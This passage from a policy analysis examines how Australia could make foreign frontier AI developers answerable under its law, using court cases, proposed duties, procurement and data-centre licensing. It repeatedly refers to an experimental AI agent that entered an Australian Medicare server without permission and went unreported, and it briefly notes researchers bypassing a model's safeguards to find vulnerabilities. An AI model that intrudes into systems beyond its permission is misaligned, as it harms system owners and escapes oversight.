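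Australian law would also need to deal with companies that change their legal form. According to eSafety, Twitter, a Delaware company, did this when it merged into X Corp, a Nevada company. X tried to use the merger to avoid the eSafety Commissioner's questions but failed, and eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that the court ordered X to pay the Commissioner's costs. The European Union avoids some of these problems by requiring foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Australia could do the same and require the representative to be reachable by phone at all hours.

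Collecting a penalty is harder than delivering a notice. American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, so the regulator would have to look for the company's assets in Australia, such as bank accounts, money owed by Australian customers and shares in a local subsidiary. The regulator could not take the subsidiary's own property unless Parliament made the subsidiary liable too, because it is a separate legal entity.

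This puts a practical limit on penalties. The large developer in the earlier invented example has A$500 million a year in Australian sales and faces a maximum penalty of A$2 billion. If it keeps a fifth of those sales as profit, it would need 20 years to earn the money back, so it might prefer to leave without paying. It would have more reason to stay if it had assets in Australia that it couldn't take with it, or if it feared being punished in a larger market for defying a court.

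### The church video

The best-known test of these limits concerned an 11-second video of an attacker stabbing a bishop during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, Sydney, on 15 April 2024. The next day the eSafety Commissioner ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing the video. X agreed to block them for anyone with an Australian internet address. Australians could still see the posts through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, so the Commissioner asked the Federal Court to make X hide them from everyone worldwide.

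The court granted a temporary order in April but refused to extend it on 13 May. Justice Kennett (2024), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp [2024] FCA 499*, agreed with the Commissioner that the Act protected everyone physically in Australia, including people using private networks, and that X could breach it through conduct overseas. But he decided that worldwide removal went beyond what was "reasonable", because it would let an Australian official decide what people with no connection to Australia could see. He relied on the comity of nations, the principle that countries respect one another's authority over their own affairs.

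Both sides' experts on American law agreed that a US court would not enforce the order. Kennett did not think this excused X from being held to account, but wrote that an injunction was "not a sensible way of doing that".

The case settled less than people often assume, because the judge was considering only a temporary order and had a weekend to decide. The Federal Court of Australia's online file for *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024) shows that the Commissioner discontinued the case on 5 June, before any final ruling. The decision also depended on the wording of one section. Parliament could write a law that clearly required worldwide action, but American courts could still ignore it.

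A duty to report an intrusion into a Medicare server fits within these limits. It concerns a computer in Australia and doesn't restrict what anyone in another country can see or do. An order to keep all experimental agents off the internet would be more like worldwide removal, because it would govern research in California that mostly has nothing to do with Australia. The regulator could make a narrower order, such as one requiring a company to keep its agents away from every address ending in gov.au. That would have covered the Medicare portal, but not the many hospitals, universities and businesses with other addresses.

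### Three situations for a new law

The government says its six proposed duties will apply to companies that "wish to operate in Australia". How well each duty would work depends on where the model is and what it does:

| Proposed duty | Model offered to Australians | Model trained in Australia | Model tested abroad that enters an Australian system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Can be a condition of selling the product | Officials could inspect the site | Hard to check from Australia |
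| Managing serious risks | Binding for the released model | Binding from the start of training | Binding only if the law covers internal models overseas |
| Independent evaluation | Officials can test the public version, but need the company's help to go further | Early access can be a condition of training | The company could refuse to provide the model |
| Incident reports | Binding | Binding | Binding if the law covers intrusions into Australian systems from anywhere |
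| Published frameworks | Easy to require | Easy to require | Useful only if the framework covers internal models |
| Following updated rules | The company must adapt or stop selling | The company must adapt or train elsewhere | Depends on how much the company values its Australian business |

Australia has a clear legal basis for regulating a foreign developer when Australians pay the developer directly to use its model. The basis is less clear when they use the model through another company's cloud service, or download it free from a developer with no Australian office. Parliament could settle the cloud question by covering models that a developer supplies through another company.

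Training in Australia raises few jurisdictional problems, since the computers and some of the staff are in the country. A court could order the company to preserve its logs and send someone to collect them. However, a company could train a model in Sydney and test its agents from San Francisco, and Australian officials would be unable to observe the testing, which is the part that went wrong in June.

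The Medicare intrusion involved a model that OpenAI ran abroad and did not offer to Australians. A law that covered only a company's "operations in Australia" would probably miss it, while a law that covered companies operating in Australia, wherever they ran their models, would include it because OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Australians. Drafters could easily choose the narrower wording by accident.

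Even the broader wording would miss a developer with no Australian business. The federal hacking offences can already apply to someone overseas if the result of their conduct occurs in Australia. Parliament could use the same test for incident reports, so that any developer whose agent entered an Australian system had to report it. The regulator might be unable to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the country, but it could record the unpaid penalty and demand payment if the company later wanted to sell there.

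Getting the evidence would still be difficult. Since 2024, an agreement with the United States has let Australian authorities order data directly from American technology companies, but only for crimes that carry at least three years in prison, and the basic hacking offence carries two. The agreement also generally bars orders that target American companies themselves. So police would have to ask the US government for help, which is slow. For a regulator, it is more practical to require companies that operate in Australia to produce their own records, wherever they keep them.

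### Government as a customer

Australian agencies buy AI services, and a contract can impose duties that the law does not. Without waiting for the 2027 legislation, the government could use its contracts to require every supplier of a frontier model to report within 72 hours if any of the supplier's AI agents, including experimental ones, enters an Australian government system without permission. If a supplier failed to report, the agency could end the contract. The Joint Select Committee's report also makes recommendations on federal procurement, according to Piper Alderman.

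Some technology companies want the government to go further and buy Australian. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reports that local firms and AI experts told a parliamentary hearing the government should bypass free trade agreements if necessary. Australia's agreement with the United States generally requires it to treat American bidders no worse than local ones for the contracts it covers. Excluding American bidders would invite a dispute, but a reporting clause for all suppliers would treat American and Australian companies the same.

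The clause would help only with companies that want government work. It would also be weak if the agency had no other supplier, because ending the contract would hurt the agency more than the company.

### Data centres and the infrastructure licence

Frontier companies need permission for the large data centres they want to use. When the Medicare breach became public, OpenAI's planned site in Sydney was still waiting for state approval. According to TimesLIVE, Anthropic had a local partner for a 2.16-gigawatt site in Queensland that needed approval from the state and from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the federal government on foreign investments.

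The federal government's expectations for data centres, published in March, were non-binding guidance. The committee's recommendation 25 proposes replacing them with a national licensing framework to enforce standards on matters such as power, water and location, with state and local planning authorities keeping a role. Piper Alderman notes that the committee left open who would need a licence, who would issue it and how it would fit with planning approvals. The committee also considered what communities should get from data centres' developers and tenants, including jobs, training and access to computing power.

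A licence covering electricity and water would not make an AI agent safer. The Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation* proposes more direct safety rules, under which companies that train high-risk agents in Australia, or use Australian infrastructure, would have to prove that their systems are safe and report serious problems. Hayley Teasdale, the academy's head of science policy, adds that strong controls should stay in place even when developers deliberately lower a model's safeguards to test it. This kind of control was missing in June, when OpenAI's experimental model ran without the full safeguards of its public products.

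The licence would have to bind OpenAI, which would be a customer at the Sydney site, as well as NEXTDC, which is developing it. If NEXTDC alone held a licence, OpenAI could comply with every rule about the building while its agents in the United States broke into Australian servers. A better condition would require major tenants to report any incident affecting an Australian system, wherever the model was running. OpenAI would have accepted that duty in return for using the site, so it would have less reason to complain that Australia was regulating conduct in California.

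Before a company builds a data centre in Australia, it can choose another country instead. Afterwards it can move its software and perhaps its chips, but not the building or the power supply. That could give the government more influence once the site is open, but by then Australian businesses may depend on it, and closing it would punish them too. It is safer to write the conditions into the first approval and enforce them with fines or limits on expansion.

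Using approvals as leverage also conflicts with promising to make them easier. Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment* tells investors that the new standards will speed up approvals. Faster approvals are compatible with strict conditions if those conditions are clear from the start, but not if officials delay projects to extract promises the rules don't require.

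### What local training would bring

The government believes it will gain access to frontier companies' technology, and influence over how they use it, if they train models in Australia. Its cyber security chief has urged OpenAI and Anthropic to train models there, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). Albanese has warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies" but has also said he is serious about attracting frontier investment, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

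Some of this benefit is real, because the early access that the committee wants would let the Australian Signals Directorate examine a model months before its release. Local staff would also be within reach of a court. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* says the committee also backed reserving computing capacity for domestic use, which could let Australian researchers run their own tests.

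Every condition tied to local training gives companies a reason to train elsewhere. A company that trained in Texas could avoid most of the committee's conditions and still sell the finished model to Australians. TimesLIVE reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already frustrated by the government's refusal to exempt them from copyright law. The safety conditions would give companies less reason to train elsewhere if they applied to every frontier model sold in Australia, and if the extra terms for local training covered only matters that need a local site, such as inspections.

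Ownership would still matter, because an American company that trains a model in Sydney remains subject to US government orders. In June 2026, one such order applied to foreign users regardless of where they were.

### The June interruption

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

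A report by Amazon researchers prompted the controls. The researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and had been available only to selected partners. It returned first to a group of US organisations, after the government approved their access on 26 June.

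The interruption to Fable 5 lasted about 19 days. Bove (2026) rounds this down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while Sobhan (2026) gives about three weeks in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Independent reporting supports the main facts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. The commerce secretary later confirmed that the department had relaxed the controls.

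Australians lost access to two models from one company, but still had Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Australian Academy of Science therefore overstated the effect of the controls when it wrote in its submission to the committee that they had left Australia "without access to frontier AI capability". But the academy is right that nobody can predict how long the next interruption will last. It might also be wider, since the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at around the same time as the controls, according to Sobhan.

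The episode shows that the United States has much more influence over these companies than Australia does. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious misuse, and staff and computing power to help with testing. It described these commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work. Australia's agreement with Anthropic, signed about three months earlier, contains no comparable promise of early access.

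Losing access to a model doesn't protect a country from AI agents. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, while Australians were blocked from using Anthropic's most powerful models. If Australia drove a frontier company out of its market, the company's agents could still reach Australian websites, and the regulator would lose its best means of punishing the company.

A company can threaten to withdraw its services. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news on its Australian service for about a week to protest against a bill that would make platforms pay publishers. It also blocked the pages of health departments and emergency services. Facebook restored news after the government agreed to amend the bill, which Parliament then passed. If a hospital or bank had built its systems around one frontier model, losing that model for a week would disrupt it much more than losing news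 on Facebook.

Australia can reduce this risk by making sure important services can switch suppliers. Open-weight models are another fallback, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that an agency already holds. Murray argues that such models are only months behind the best American ones. An agency that relied on one would have to provide its own safeguards and monitoring.

### American objections

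The US government has objected to several Australian technology laws, including the ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and levies on platforms that carry news. It also opposed the Digital Duty of Care. In September the Trump administration told a parliamentary committee that it had "serious concerns" about the duty, including how Australia would decide which harms were foreseeable. On 24 November the US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vague definitions and penalties of up to 5 per cent of global revenue would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. He also complained of "disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies", according to WFTV.

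So far this pressure has made little visible difference. The government accepted the higher penalty despite the objections, and Parliament passed the law the day after Brat's warning. Ministers have also kept their position on copyright. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told TimesLIVE that the Australians either didn't expect a backlash or had decided that domestic politics favoured action.

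The Office of AI is to design the new standards in consultation with industry and trading partners, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*. American officials may therefore be able to influence the bill before the public reads it, when their influence would be harder to see. Australia could reduce suspicion of such influence by publishing what foreign governments ask for.

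The US government would have a weaker argument against incident reporting than against online safety rules, because requiring a company to report a break-in doesn't censor anyone. It would also presumably expect to be told if an Australian AI agent got into one of its own servers. Its complaint about unequal burdens has more force. Most of the companies with offices and customers in Australia are American, so a law that depended on local business would cover them but not a Chinese developer that released its models for free and had no Australian presence. Applying the reporting duty to any agent that enters an Australian system would address that complaint, at least formally.

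### Acting first or matching others

Australia would gain from copying European or Californian rules because companies already have staff and documents to meet them. Few companies would leave a market as large as the EU, and California can enforce its penalties because the companies have their headquarters there. An Australian regulator that asked for the same safety framework would get most of the benefit at little extra cost.

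Acting alone is riskier for a country with a small share of these companies' customers. But other countries can adopt similar rules, which makes it harder for a company to avoid them by leaving. Johanna Weaver, of the Tech Policy Design Institute, told TimesLIVE that Australia's record of regulating technology despite US resistance puts it in a position to lead a campaign for better AI rules. Discussing the Digital Duty of Care, Lisa Given, an information sciences expert at RMIT University, told WFTV that countries have a better chance of changing how big technology companies design their systems if they pass similar laws together.

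Relying on partner institutes would cost less, but they can share only what companies and their own governments allow. Their role is also to test models, whereas Australia's problem in June was a missing report.

Australia could rely on foreign rules for some duties and write its own for others. It could accept foreign safety frameworks and evaluations where they meet its needs, but set its own rule for intrusions into Australian systems, which the foreign laws largely do not cover. That rule would be narrow enough to defend in a trade dispute and simple enough for other countries to copy.

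Enforcement would still depend on help from abroad. An international agreement between securities regulators, which began in 2002, is a useful model. It allows a regulator to ask a foreign counterpart to obtain records and testimony for an investigation. If Australia and California had a similar arrangement for AI, an Australian official investigating an intrusion could ask a Californian regulator to demand the company's logs.
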